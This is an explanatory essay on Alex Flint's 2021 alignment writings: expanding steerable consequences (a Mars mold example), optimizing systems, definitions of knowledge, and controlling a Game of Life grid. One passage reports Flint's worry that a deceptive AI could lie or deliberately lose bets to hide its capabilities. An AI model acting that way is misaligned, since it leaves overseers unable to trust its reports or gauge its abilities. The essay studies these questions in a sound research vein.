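# Alex Flint's "Life and expanding steerable consequences"

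## What Flint means by expanding steerable consequences

"Life and expanding steerable consequences" is a short essay that Alex Flint published on 7 May 2021 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. Flint describes himself as an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. In the essay, he proposes a way to see why AI matters without relying on the notion of intelligence.

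In the summer of 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on humanity's long-run prospects, granted Flint $80,000 to study optimization, knowledge and agency. The fund's report on those grants, *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, quotes his application, in which he said he wanted to find the frames that AI researchers use without noticing, so that they can decide whether to keep them. In the essay, he tries replacing one such frame by asking what a person could decide about the distant future by altering a thing now, instead of how clever that thing is.

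### The rock, the mold and the colony

Flint sorts objects by whether their steerable consequences shrink or grow over time. An object's steerable consequences are the effects that someone could predictably bring about by changing its initial configuration.

Flint's first example is a small rock on a table. If someone moves it to the left, papers it was holding down may blow about, or somebody may notice and put it back. Flint grants that the move also changes something everywhere, for as long as the universe lasts, because the rock pulls by gravity on every other object. But nobody can use those changes. After a few decades, the consequences are too complicated to predict, even if the person moving the rock can put it anywhere. People could agree to treat the rock as a signal, but Flint sets such cases aside because the people would then be doing the steering.

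The contrasting object is about the same size. Flint supposes that scientists have found or engineered a mold that thrives on Mars, and that they put one specimen there with some food. This is a big assumption, because the average temperature on Mars is −55°C, according to *Facts about Mars*, from the European Space Agency (ESA). If it holds, the mold's descendants could be all over the surface in a few decades. Much about that future remains unpredictable, but we can safely predict that the mold will multiply and spread outwards from where it landed.

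The scientists could also alter the specimen before launch so that it grows only under certain conditions. If they chose the conditions well, they could confine the mold to the northern hemisphere, to low ground, or to high ground. They would control what a planet looks like decades later by rearranging atoms in an object the size of a rock, without spreading the mold themselves. Flint calls this expanding steerability. A small object has it if its initial configuration can predictably determine large-scale effects far into the future.

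Flint's last example is the human being. Put a small colony on the far side of the universe with supplies and life support, and after thousands or tens of thousands of years a spacefaring civilization may be rearranging that part of the cosmos. This is the least worked out of his examples. Unlike with the northern-hemisphere mold, he does not say which change to the first colonists would lead to which civilization, and thousands of years of politics would come between the two. It is a fair guess that a colony would transform its surroundings, but the definition also requires the much stronger claim that someone could choose the transformation by picking the colonists or writing their founding documents.

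Flint requires that the effects be predictable and that different initial configurations select different effects. The rock's gravity meets neither requirement. Moving a one-kilogram rock by ten centimetres changes its pull on something ten metres away by about 10⁻¹⁴ metres per second squared, roughly a millionth of a billionth of Earth's gravity. Collisions among air molecules amplify even differences that small, until the detailed motion of the air is quite unlike what it would have been, and no one can calculate how. The forecast for thirty years ahead is therefore uncertain, and it is the same whether the rock goes left or right, so the person moving it has no reason to expect the two choices to lead to different futures.

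### Putting numbers on it

Flint gives no formula. The one that follows is a reconstruction and not his, but it captures both requirements and makes it possible to test the idea on cases that he does not discuss. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define it for a sender and a receiver, as the amount of information that the received signal contains on average about the transmitted one. For any two uncertain quantities C and F,

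I(C; F) = H(F) − H(F | C)

H(F) is the entropy of F, which measures the uncertainty about F in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(F | C) is the average uncertainty about F that remains once you know C.

Let C be the choice of initial configuration, and let F be a coarse-grained feature of the world at some later time t, meaning a large-scale fact that ignores microscopic detail, such as which hemisphere has mold on it. We measure steerability by the mutual information between C and F and by the size of the region F describes, counting only the parts whose state depends on C. An object has expanding steerability if this region grows far beyond the object while the mutual information stays well above zero, without people intervening along the way.

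Each of Flint's requirements corresponds to one of the entropies. If the same thing happens whatever anyone chooses, H(F) is close to zero and there is nothing to select. If the outcome is unpredictable even to someone who knows the choice, H(F | C) is as large as H(F), so their difference is zero. The rock is an example of the second case, because the weather thirty years from now is very uncertain and knowing where the rock went removes none of that uncertainty.

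On Mars, the scientists can choose among four variants of the mold: unrestricted, northern, low-altitude and high-altitude. If they pick one at random with equal odds, their choice carries log₂(4) = 2 bits, so a feature of the planet can reveal at most 2 bits about it, and may reveal less. Suppose F records only which hemisphere holds most of the mold. Much of the low ground on Mars is in the north and much of the high ground is in the south, so F is "north" for the northern and low-altitude variants, "south" for the high-altitude variant and "neither" for the unrestricted one. These values have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so F reveals 1.5 bits. A finer map would reveal the other half bit by distinguishing the northern variant from the low-altitude one, because the low-altitude mold would fill the deep Hellas basin in the south and the northern mold would not.

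Biology could take away more, because natural selection favors mutants that lose the restriction and spread onto ground the restricted mold leaves empty. If each restricted variant has a one-in-five chance of losing its restriction and overrunning the planet, the 2 bits fall to about 1.4. If the restriction is certain to fail eventually, they fall to zero, because mold will cover Mars whatever the scientists chose. The consequences would be just as vast, but nobody would be steering them. Flint's example depends on engineering that withstands this pressure for decades, which he does not mention.

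The size of the region is easier to estimate. NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* lists a mean radius of 3,389.5 kilometres, which gives a surface area of about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ square metres. ESA notes that this is about as much as all the land on Earth. The whole surface counts, because at any spot on Mars, mold will grow under at least one of the four variants and won't under at least one other. A specimen ten centimetres square covers 0.01 square metres, so whoever prepares it selects the state of an area about 10¹⁶ times larger.

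### What expands

The word "expanding" might suggest that the scientists' choice comes to carry more and more information as the mold spreads. It cannot. Their choice affects Mars only through the specimen they send: given the full physical state of the specimen and the planet on landing day, knowing what the scientists had picked would add nothing to a forecast. Klyubin and colleagues build a similar assumption into their own model and call it conditional independence from the past. Wherever it holds, a theorem known as the data processing inequality applies. It states that in a chain of causes where each stage depends on the start only through the stage before, no later stage can carry more information about the start than an earlier one. Writing X₀ for the full state of the world on landing day and Xₜ for its full state at time t,

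I(C; F) ≤ I(C; Xₜ) ≤ I(C; X₀) ≤ 2 bits

The mold's growth changes where the information is. On landing day, the two bits are in the specimen's genes, and a large-scale map of Mars shows neither of them. As the mold grows, the information in the map rises from zero towards the maximum of two bits, and after some decades an observer in orbit can tell which variant the scientists sent. The territory those two bits control grows, which violates no theorem.

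The ceiling also limits how precise the steering can be. A genome of thirty million base pairs, an ordinary size for a mold, stores at most sixty million bits. A map that marks every square metre of Mars as moldy or bare takes 140 trillion bits. Even a perfect genetic engineer could therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible maps. The low-altitude mold would trace an intricate boundary around every crater and valley, but that detail would come from the terrain, since the scientists would specify little more than that the mold should grow at low altitude.

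### Which features, and whose predictions

The same reasoning is a problem for Flint's treatment of the rock. In reversible physics, the present state of the world fixes its past as well as its future, so nothing erases the difference between a rock moved left and a rock moved right. The full microscopic state Xₜ always contains that one bit, spread over a region that grows at up to the speed of light. The same is true of the difference between two variants of the mold, so on a complete microscopic description the rock's consequences expand just as far as the mold's. The two cases differ only when we limit the description to coarse-grained features.

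Whether consequences are steerable also depends on who is predicting them. The entropies in the formula measure a particular predictor's uncertainty about the rest of the world. A being who knew the position of every molecule could work out which nudge of the rock would bring a storm to Lisbon in thirty years, and so could use the rock as an instrument of control. Flint writes of consequences too unpredictable for "us", and much of his argument depends on that choice of predictor.

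The best answer to whether the distinction is subjective comes from an old dispute in thermodynamics. The dispute is about whether macrostates, the large-scale states such as "gas at this temperature and pressure", belong to nature or only reflect human ignorance. Shalizi and Moore argue in *What Is a Macrostate?* that they do both. The quantities that can be measured depend on the observer. But once those are given, the observer cannot group microscopic states into large-scale ones at will, because the present large-scale state must contain everything relevant to forecasting the next one. Whether a grouping meets this requirement depends on the system's dynamics.

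In Flint's examples, people choose to look at mold cover by region, and physics and biology then determine whether the scientists' choice shows up in it. Two observers who agree on the feature and on what they know about Mars will compute the same number of bits. The amount of knowledge required isn't arbitrary either. Steering with the mold takes some genetics and an altitude map, while steering with the rock takes something close to the state of every molecule in the atmosphere. This argument supports a weaker claim than Flint's opening, where he writes as though the world contained two types of object. It shows that expanding steerability is a relation between an object, a set of features and a state of knowledge. Still, for any predictor remotely like a human being, the mold has expanding steerable consequences and the rock does not.

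### Empowerment

Researchers have worked with a closely related formula since 2005. Klyubin and colleagues define an agent's empowerment as the maximum mutual information, over all ways of choosing its actions, between a sequence of those actions and its sensor reading some steps later. An agent whose actions make no difference to what it senses scores zero. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states that an agent with perfect control over N distinguishable states scores log₂(N) bits. With N = 4, that is two bits, the same as the mold's score. Like steerability, empowerment concerns what could happen. In *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani stress that an agent can be able to change its future without doing so.

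The measures differ in whose view of an agent's control counts. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately ignore how much control an agent appears to have from a "god's eye view". A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to your empowerment. Flint needs the outside view, because his mold requires no sensors and the scientists who chose the variant may be dead before it reaches the poles. Empowerment also ignores how large the consequences are, so a heater dial with four positions can score as high as a mold with four possible outcomes for a planet.

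Newer versions of empowerment differ from Flint's idea in other ways. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) measures influence on the future state of a whole system or of selected components, which is close to a coarse-grained feature. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), a person can watch the situation unfold and adjust each action, whereas Flint's scientists make a single decision before launch.

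### Fire, crystals and viruses

Ordinary things that spread are harder cases for the definition than rocks. A lit match dropped in a dry forest has effects that predictably outgrow the match, but whether anyone can steer them depends on what counts as the match's initial configuration. Flint allows the rock to be placed anywhere, so on a generous reading the match's location counts too. A person who can choose which of eight separate valleys to burn then controls 3 bits of information about many square kilometres, though that information fades as the forest grows back. On the stricter reading that fits the mold example, the person may only rearrange the object's atoms. This gives them almost no control, because one match lights much the same fire as another, and how the fire spreads depends on fuel, wind and slope.

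A seed crystal is a better candidate for a counterexample. Sodium chlorate dissolved in water has no handedness, but its crystals come in left-handed and right-handed forms. If a seed of one form is dropped into a stirred solution that holds more salt than it can keep dissolved, most of the new crystals take the seed's form. The internal arrangement of a speck therefore predictably determines one bit of information about a whole vat. The speck is not alive, and it needs no help once it is in the solution. Its growth ends when the surplus salt runs out, but the mold's growth also ends, at the limits of Mars. To exclude the crystal, Flint has to require a larger scale, and probably also surroundings that nobody has prepared. Otherwise, the crystal refutes his claim that nothing non-biological on Earth yet has the property.

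The virus comes closest to the mold. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control the country's rabbits, and within a few years it had spread across much of the rabbits' range. It killed them in enormous numbers and left native animals alone, so by choosing this virus the scientists had selected which species would collapse across a large part of the continent. That feature of the outcome was steerable over decades. The scientists had also chosen a strain that killed nearly every rabbit it infected, but the virus's deadliness was steerable over only a few years, because milder strains kept their hosts alive for longer, spread better, and soon took over.

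Viruses that infect humans are a less clear case because they spread through people, who close borders and develop vaccines. Flint rightly discounts effects that need human involvement, since by the formula alone, a sealed letter with orders for a general would be one of the most steerable objects on Earth.

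## How steerability relates to Flint's accounts of optimization and knowledge

"Life and expanding steerable consequences" never mentions optimization and leaves open what, if anything, the mold knows about Mars. Flint wrote about optimization the year before and about knowledge in the weeks after. Connecting these writings to the essay requires interpretation, but they support the connection well.

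### Optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (June 2020), Flint argues that a computer program solving a mathematical problem and a team of people building a house are both optimizing systems. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations, the target configuration set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. For example, if someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it back up in the morning. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes the arrangement in which they all come to rest.

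Flint's smallest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with the guess x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce

(x² − 2)²

This quantity is zero when x² is 2. At each step, the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope, 4x(x² − 2), from its estimate of x, and it stops when the slope is almost zero, after about 1,300 steps. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, the next steps move the new value back towards 1.41421, and the final output is the same. Most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites a variable while they run.

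Flint writes that this works for every number the computer can represent, which isn't quite right. The quantity is also zero at −1.41421, so an estimate overwritten with −3 settles there. If the estimate is overwritten with 100, it overshoots further at every step and never converges. The basin of the positive root includes everything from just above zero to about 15.8. These exceptions don't contradict Flint's definition, because he holds that every basin has an edge. But they show that a person with access to the variable can choose the sign of the answer and can't otherwise change it without breaking the program.

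His other main example is a tree in a sealed region 100 metres across. Whether it begins as a seed or a sapling, it grows towards its maximum size, which depends on how far it can transport sugars up and down its trunk. If someone cuts off a branch, or even fells the tree at its base, it grows back. Unlike the house, which has separate builders, the tree has no part that optimizes the rest. Even its DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell around it. Natural selection explains why such trees exist, but it doesn't make this one grow.

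Flint compares optimizing systems by three measures. Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb and still reach its targets. Duality is how cleanly an observer can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. It is high for a robot moving a vase and absent in a tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while it keeps optimizing. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

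### Steering an optimizing system

An optimizing system reaches the same end from many starting points, so the end carries little information about the start. Steering requires the opposite, because the end must carry information about which start somebody chose. In terms of mutual information, an optimizing system keeps I(D; F) close to zero, where D is a disturbance and F is the large-scale outcome. A steerable object needs I(C; F) to stay well above zero, where C is someone's choice. An object can do both only if most changes make no difference to the outcome and a few make a lasting one. For example, the Martian mold would grow back after a dust storm buried half of it, but a small change to its genes before launch would alter where it grows for decades.

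That combination is very close to retargetability, and Flint had already described its use in 2020. He wrote that we care about basins because we can "tip the world into such a basin and then let go". If we can also find changes that make a system's targets match our own goals, we can navigate from one basin to another. Scientists do both when they choose a mold's genes to suit their goals and then launch it.

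Retargetability isn't enough by itself, because none of Flint's three measures covers how large an area a system affects. Suppose a robot's goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. Flipping the sign of one calculation can make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, but that steers only the ball. A large effect isn't enough either. In a comment listed in *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, Flint denies that a bomb is an optimizing system, because the set of states it leads to isn't small compared with the set it can start from. A bomb also isn't very steerable, since rearranging its parts mostly changes the size of the explosion.

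Expanding steerability therefore looks like retargetability plus growth in the region affected. A single tree eventually stops growing, but a spreading species continues to expand because each mature individual releases seeds or spores that grow elsewhere. Flint's example of one tree in a sealed region obscures this, since the same tree on open ground might start a forest. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (2026), which cites his definition, distinguishes things that can reproduce by themselves from those, such as viruses, that rely on the reproductive machinery of others. Because of this reliance, a virus can expand only as far as its hosts do.

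Flint's remarks about trees seem to count against this account, but the difficulty he describes depends on when someone makes the change. Steerability concerns an object's initial configuration, and a growing thing is easiest to retarget at that stage. Flint rates a tree as only partly retargetable, because anyone who wanted it to grow leaves of another shape would have to modify the DNA in all its cells at once. If that were true of the mold, nobody could steer it. But a tree begins as one fertilized egg cell, and an edit to that cell reaches every leaf, because the cell copies its DNA each time it divides. In a mature tree, the same edit would take trillions of simultaneous changes. The scientists can likewise edit one spore on Earth, whereas thirty years later they would have to edit mold all over Mars. Copying also protects the edit from damage, since if a few cells are damaged, all the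 others still have the instructions.

Steering can work without any optimization. Flint points out that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. People can steer asteroids for the same reason. Changing the speed of an asteroid on a nearly circular orbit by one centimetre per second moves it about 19,000 kilometres from where it would have been after twenty years. That is three times the Earth's radius and could determine whether the asteroid hits us. The plan works because space is nearly empty, so little disturbs the asteroid. On the surface of Mars, with its storms and uneven ground, a plan that needed an undisturbed path would fail within days, while the mold would grow around the obstacles. Optimization is therefore not part of the definition of steerability, but long-range steering in messy surroundings is hard without it.

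### Disputes over the definition

The fullest criticism of *The ground of optimization* is a review written for LessWrong's retrospective on 2020 posts. The reviewer argued that Flint had restated the standard idea of an attractor, a connection Flint acknowledges, and had left out learning, which lets an agent steer a whole class of universes without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore learning and speak only of "optimization risks", the list will include pandemics, runaway global warming, and a particle accelerator triggering a bubble of altered vacuum that swallows everything around it, even though these dangers call for quite different remedies.

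Requiring steerability removes some optimizers from the reviewer's list. A vacuum bubble would expand enormously, but nobody could choose its effects after setting it off, because all such bubbles have the same effects. Runaway warming offers little more choice. Bacteria stay on the list because people can alter their genes. Steerability therefore covers fewer things than the reviewer's list of optimizers but more than the reviewer's agents, since it includes the mold, which doesn't learn anything.

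Others define optimization by what happens inside a system. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger mentions Flint's post and then defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible plans or actions according to some objective. Trees and molds do no such search, so Hubinger's definition would exclude something that could transform a planet. Flint's definition therefore fits better with steerability.

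The research group Dovetail has since generalized Flint's account of optimization. *Order-theoretic optimization* replaces the target set with an ordering of states and treats optimization as movement up that ordering over time, with or without an optimizer. This avoids a sharp line between success and failure, which the reviewer had also disliked. An ordering can show that a system is moving up, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize requires something more, such as a probability measure. Dovetail's page *Optimization* acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what the word means, formally and intuitively.

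Physics raises a more basic difficulty. Flint defines an optimizing system as physically closed, but because reversible physics never erases a difference, a closed system cannot funnel many microscopic states into few. A target set described in full microscopic detail must be at least as large as the basin that flows into it. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), concludes that an agent can reduce the entropy only of some part of the world. It can release heat into the surroundings, or absorb the part's disorder into its own memory by measuring it. It can also use information it already has. For an agent A and a part M of its surroundings,

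H(A, M) = H(A) + H(M) − I(A; M)

If the agent erases from M only the information that its own memory also holds, H(M) falls by I(A; M), M no longer shares any information with the agent, and the joint entropy H(A, M) stays the same. The agent has made M more orderly without adding disorder anywhere, so on this analysis, information about a thing is a physical resource for controlling it.

### What it means for knowledge to accumulate

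Flint had suspected a link of this kind. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), he explains that he wants to recognize entities that might gain significant power over the future, and that he thinks knowledge of one's environment is a prerequisite for power over it. The post appeared on 24 May, seventeen days after the steerability essay, so the essay did not build on it. The post opens a sequence, *The accumulation of knowledge*, about a single question. If somebody points to one region of a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and claims that knowledge is accumulating there, what physical fact would make the claim true? Flint tries four answers and rejects them all.

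A region can hold knowledge about its surroundings without resembling them. For example, a computer file can store a chart of a coast as a pattern of electric charges that looks nothing like the coastline.

Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on format. An experimenter could set up the container many times with an object in different places and check whether the state of the region predicts the object's position. A computer that finds the object with a camera passes this test, but so does the computer's metal case, because light from the object strikes the case and disturbs its atoms. By this measure, a rock orbiting the Earth has enormous knowledge of human affairs, though nobody can use the traces of the world it carries. The rock on the table has the reverse problem, because it affects the whole universe in ways nobody can use. A commenter called duck_master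 was willing to say that the orbiting rock has knowledge. Flint replied that he was looking for information that is ready for action.

He next requires a digital abstraction layer, a grouping of microscopic configurations in which the present group is enough to predict the next one. In computer memory, electrons can sit in a cell in countless ways, but only whether the cell is "high" or "low" affects what the program does next. Shalizi and Moore place a similar condition on macrostates. Flint's requirement excludes the faint imprints on the rock but not computers or genomes. It fails to distinguish a device that records everything from a machine that has worked out what the recordings mean. By the data processing inequality, turning recordings into a model cannot add information about the world, so the recorder contains at least as much information as the machine with the model. Yet Flint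 would be only mildly concerned to find that his robot vacuum cleaner stored its sensor data, and much more concerned if it had derived a sophisticated model of human psychology from them.

The last attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, looks for knowledge in what an entity does. Knowledge makes an entity's performance depend on the world being one particular way, as in Flint's example of a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to transmit to it only once. At first, the computer's chances of success are about equally good wherever the satellite is. Just before it transmits, they are excellent if the satellite is where the computer has calculated and poor if it is anywhere else.

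Flint turns this into a test with a go-kart. A computer steers the kart, using a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn. As the kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world, swap in a left turn and resume. The kart has partly committed to going right, so it takes the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally. A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects itself, so the swap makes no difference to it. The general procedure is to let an agent run in one environment, "kidnap" it into another, and compare its performance there with how it would have done if it had started there. The average shortfall across many similar environments measures the knowledge the agent had accumulated.

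A bumping kart that also saves all its sensor data shows no shortfall, so the test handles the case where the abstraction-layer account failed. But an agent may also fall short because time in the first environment has worn it out, a weakness in the test that Flint does not discuss. For example, a kart with a drained battery takes the left turn badly even if it knows nothing about the right turn.

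Flint rejects the definition because of a counterexample in which a sailing ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by that definition it contained no knowledge, although anyone who had gone aboard would have seen the knowledge on the page.

Commenters proposed several repairs. One suggested that we count the map as knowledge because we expect nearby agents to be able to read it, so a definition needs a model of those agents. Another separated how much knowledge a region contains from how easily a given agent can extract it, so the data recorder contains knowledge just as the map does, but using it takes far more computation. The most detailed proposal makes knowledge relative to an agent. A parchment holds knowledge of the coast, for a particular helmsman, to the extent that he can steer by the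 coast while looking only at the parchment. Borrowing Flint's idea of basins, the commenter says the helmsman is using the map if he would reach port on time from far fewer starting conditions without it. The commenter got stuck on maps that a helmsman could use but has no reason to.

Chloe Thompson tried the formula K(x) − K(x | r), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces a fact x, and K(x | r) is the length when the program can read the region r. She soon noticed that the formula measures the program's length but not its running time, so it leaves out much of what makes raw footage harder to use than a map.

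Flint resists the view that unused information is not knowledge because, if his vacuum cleaner were building a model of human psychology, he would want to find out before it acted on the model. Asking it questions or offering it bets may not help, since a deceptive AI could lie or deliberately lose the bets to appear less intelligent than it is. He therefore wants a definition that someone could apply by examining the machine's internals.

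### How much knowledge steering takes

If an object is to steer surroundings that its makers did not know in detail, it must get usable information about them. A genome is too small to hold a detailed map of Mars, so the low-altitude mold has to respond to altitude wherever it is. It could do this with a gene that responds to air pressure, which falls with height. The gene would give one reading, high or low, at each spot, and the mold would not need to record it.

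Such a mold would score zero on the kidnapping test. If it were moved from one valley to another after ten years, it would grow as if it had always been there. An object can therefore have expanding steerable consequences without accumulating any knowledge during its life. This can be compatible with Flint's hypothesis, because he counts what natural selection stores in genomes as accumulated knowledge. But then all the knowledge the object needs may be in place before launch, and a search for knowledge that accumulates afterwards would miss it.

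A theory from three years earlier captures this kind of built-in knowledge better. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. They measure how well a system persists by how low its entropy is at a later time τ, then compare this with a case in which they scramble the correlations between system and environment:

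value of information = H(system at τ, scrambled) − H(system at τ, actual)

The value is very low for a rock, because swapping rocks between fields does not make them crumble any faster over a year. It is also low for hurricanes, if the scrambled ones still have warm ocean below and cool air above. It is higher for birds that have hidden food in a forest, because more of them die when they are moved to a random new place and can't find their stores. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of information that must survive the scrambling for the system to last as well as before.

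Suppose the scientists send low-altitude mold to a plain or high-altitude mold to a plateau, with equal odds. The genes then carry one bit about the landing site. Scrambling the match between genes and site would put half the specimens on ground where they cannot grow, so the whole bit is semantic information, though the mold never learned it. The ship's map still has no semantic information, because scrambling it would not have changed whether the ship sank. Kolchinsky and Wolpert intend this result, since they ask what information means for the system itself. Flint asks about power over other things, which can differ from knowledge of them. For example, a bird may know its forest very well without changing it much.

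*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, proves something close to Flint's hypothesis for one class of agents. It shows that any agent able to generalize across multi-step, goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The theorem concerns agents that pursue goals by choosing actions, so it doesn't apply to a tree or a mold. A post from Dovetail's research fellowship, *seven ways to improve the internal model principle* (2025), looks for a similar result about optimizers in a broad sense. It uses an example from Imran Thobani to explain the shortcomings of a theorem from control theory that is supposed to show that a successful regulator must contain a model of its environment. High and low waves alternate hourly on a beach. If the first wave is high, it throws a radioactive rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock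 to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock's position records which kind of wave came first, and its decaying radioactivity shows how many hours have passed. Together they determine whether the current wave is high or low, so the rock meets the theorem's conditions for containing a model of the sea, even though it controls nothing. The post argues that a theorem about agents would have to cover controllers that act on the world, correct their models when the world changes, and move the world from bad states to good ones.

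## Recognizing agents by their influence in Conway's Game of Life

On 13 May 2021, six days after the steerability essay, Flint published *Agency in Conway’s Game of Life*, where he asks whether a small region can determine the fate of a large one in a world with much simpler physics than ours. He argues that we are so used to seeing living things gather resources and act that we overlook how significant it is that physics permits them, whereas we have no such habits when we look at the Game of Life.

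The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, or Life for short, around 1970. It is a grid of square cells that are each on or off and change in steps, with no players. An on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and otherwise switches off. An off cell switches on if exactly three of its neighbors are on.

A horizontal row of three on cells on an otherwise empty grid forms a pattern called a blinker. The end cells each have one on neighbor, so they switch off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below it have three, so they switch on, and the row becomes a column. One step later it is a row again. A two-by-two block of on cells never changes, and the glider, a pattern of five on cells, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. People have built logic gates from colliding streams of gliders, and have used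 those gates to build computers that can run any program.

### The control question

Flint imagines a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. You choose the state of every cell in one 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ corner without seeing the other cells, which start in random states. His control question is whether you can set the corner so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, connected it with the earlier essay by writing that the corner needs a setting with "expandable, steerable influence".

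The grid has 10⁶⁰ cells and the corner has 10⁴⁰, so you control 10⁻²⁰ of the whole, equivalent to about five square millimetres of the Earth's surface. The 10⁶⁰ steps available are enough for a glider to cross the grid more than 10²⁹ times, but they allow only one step per cell, so a single machine working cell by cell would run out of time. Whatever draws the face has to work in many places at once, which in practice means copying itself.

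Nearly all final states of the grid are out of reach, however the corner is set. Life is deterministic, so once the surroundings have been set at random, each setting of the corner leads to exactly one final state. The corner has 2^(10⁴⁰) possible settings, while the grid has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states. Some patterns also have no possible predecessor, so they can exist only at the start. Flint therefore asks for a final state close to the target, and for a target with a short description. A smiley face qualifies because a short program can draw it. As with the mold's genome, the number of bits in the corner limits the detail. At most, 10⁴⁰ bits could specify a black-and-white picture of 10⁴⁰ pixels, each covering 10¹⁰ by 10¹⁰ cells, but a recognizable face needs only a few hundred pixels.

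The random surroundings also mean that no pattern can succeed in every case. Richard Kennaway, a commenter, pointed out that they might happen to be empty except for a copy of your corner, rotated by a half-turn, in the opposite corner. Life's rules would preserve that symmetry forever, so the grid could never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Charlie Steiner made the more general point that the surroundings might contain a rival that is trying to draw something else.

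Flint responded by requiring success in most surroundings. The body of the post sets the standard at 99%, though the appendix mentions only 1%. The stricter figure seems fair, because rivals would be extremely rare. A particular pattern of n cells should appear about A/2ⁿ times among A random cells. With A = 10⁶⁰, that number is below one when n exceeds 199, so any given pattern that fits in a 14-by-14 box should appear by chance, but most larger ones should not. (The commenter who suggested this estimate mistakenly squared the area and got 20 by 20.) You would expect to find a rival with a billion-cell design only on a grid of about 2^1,000,000,000 cells.

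### Clearing the ash

Debris is a much bigger problem than rivals. A random region soon settles into what enthusiasts call ash, a scatter of blocks, blinkers and other small objects that stay where they are. A good Life engineer would find it routine to draw a face on an empty grid, but almost any contact with ash wrecks a complex pattern. Flint mentions a computer in Life that adds integers and would stop working if you switched off nearly any one of its on cells.

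Gliders can clear a little ash. In *Life inside the game of life*, a thread on a forum for enthusiasts, a contributor, itaibn, described experiments, done by January 2015, that fired gliders into ash from a fixed point. Firing one every 200 or 1,000 steps cut a path, in some runs 10,000 cells long, but firing one every 30 or 100 steps seemed not to. At 200 steps, it took about twenty gliders to lengthen the path by one cell. The results varied a lot, and itaibn ran no statistical tests. The path was only wide enough for gliders, which left no room to build anything at the far end, and attempts to widen it failed.

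A commenter on Flint's post tried to cut a wider path by slowly firing gliders along twenty adjacent lanes. The collisions made more ash than they removed, and a "stalagmite" of ash grew back towards the source. Another commenter had seen the same thing with glider guns, patterns that emit gliders at regular intervals.

As one contributor to the older thread noted, a cleaning machine only has to fail less than half the time for the number of machines to keep growing. Suppose each machine either clears a space and builds a copy of itself, with probability p, or blows itself up. If p is above one half, the descendants of a single machine eventually die out with probability (1 − p)/p, which is two-thirds for p = 0.6. But the corner has room for many machines, and if they succeed or fail independently, the chance that twelve of them and all their descendants die out is below 1%. A mediocre cleaner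 could therefore survive often enough to meet Flint's standard, as long as one explosion doesn't set off the next. To prevent that, an enthusiast has suggested that each machine could build a wall of ash between itself and its offspring.

Dave Greene, who co-wrote a book on engineering in Life, reported significant progress by October 2021. He wrote that the technology for clearing ash wasn't "entirely proven yet" but looked much more promising than a year earlier. He thought it might allow a success rate above 99% for what he called a "Very Very Slow Huge-Smiley-Face Constructor". When a reviewer asked whether Flint's post had prompted this work, Flint could cite only Greene's comment and a few private messages.

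Enthusiasts were still looking for better methods in the summer of 2026. A post in another forum thread, *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, mentions in passing a reaction that a hobbyist had just found while searching for groups of spaceships (moving patterns like the glider) that could clear ash. The remark doesn't report a working cleaner, so the control question was apparently still open.

One commenter thinks that clearing a large area is impossible, because the only way to examine ash is to fire something at it, and the collision changes the ash and usually makes it spread. On Earth, we can see a rock by the light bouncing off it, which doesn't move the rock. A machine in Life also can't detect an approaching glider before it arrives, because nothing crosses empty space diagonally faster than a glider. Life does make clearing easier in one way, because different states can lead to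 the same next state. This lets ash vanish without a trace, which the reversible physics of our world doesn't allow.

### The AI hypothesis

Flint suggests that you could succeed by building an AI in the corner, with sensors, hypotheses about its surroundings, and the goal of producing a smiley face. He conjectures that nothing very different would work. His AI hypothesis is that any physical pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so by perception, cognition and action that we would recognize as AI-like. If this is true, he writes, we might define an AI as a pattern that starts small but whose initial configuration significantly affects the eventual shape of a much larger region.

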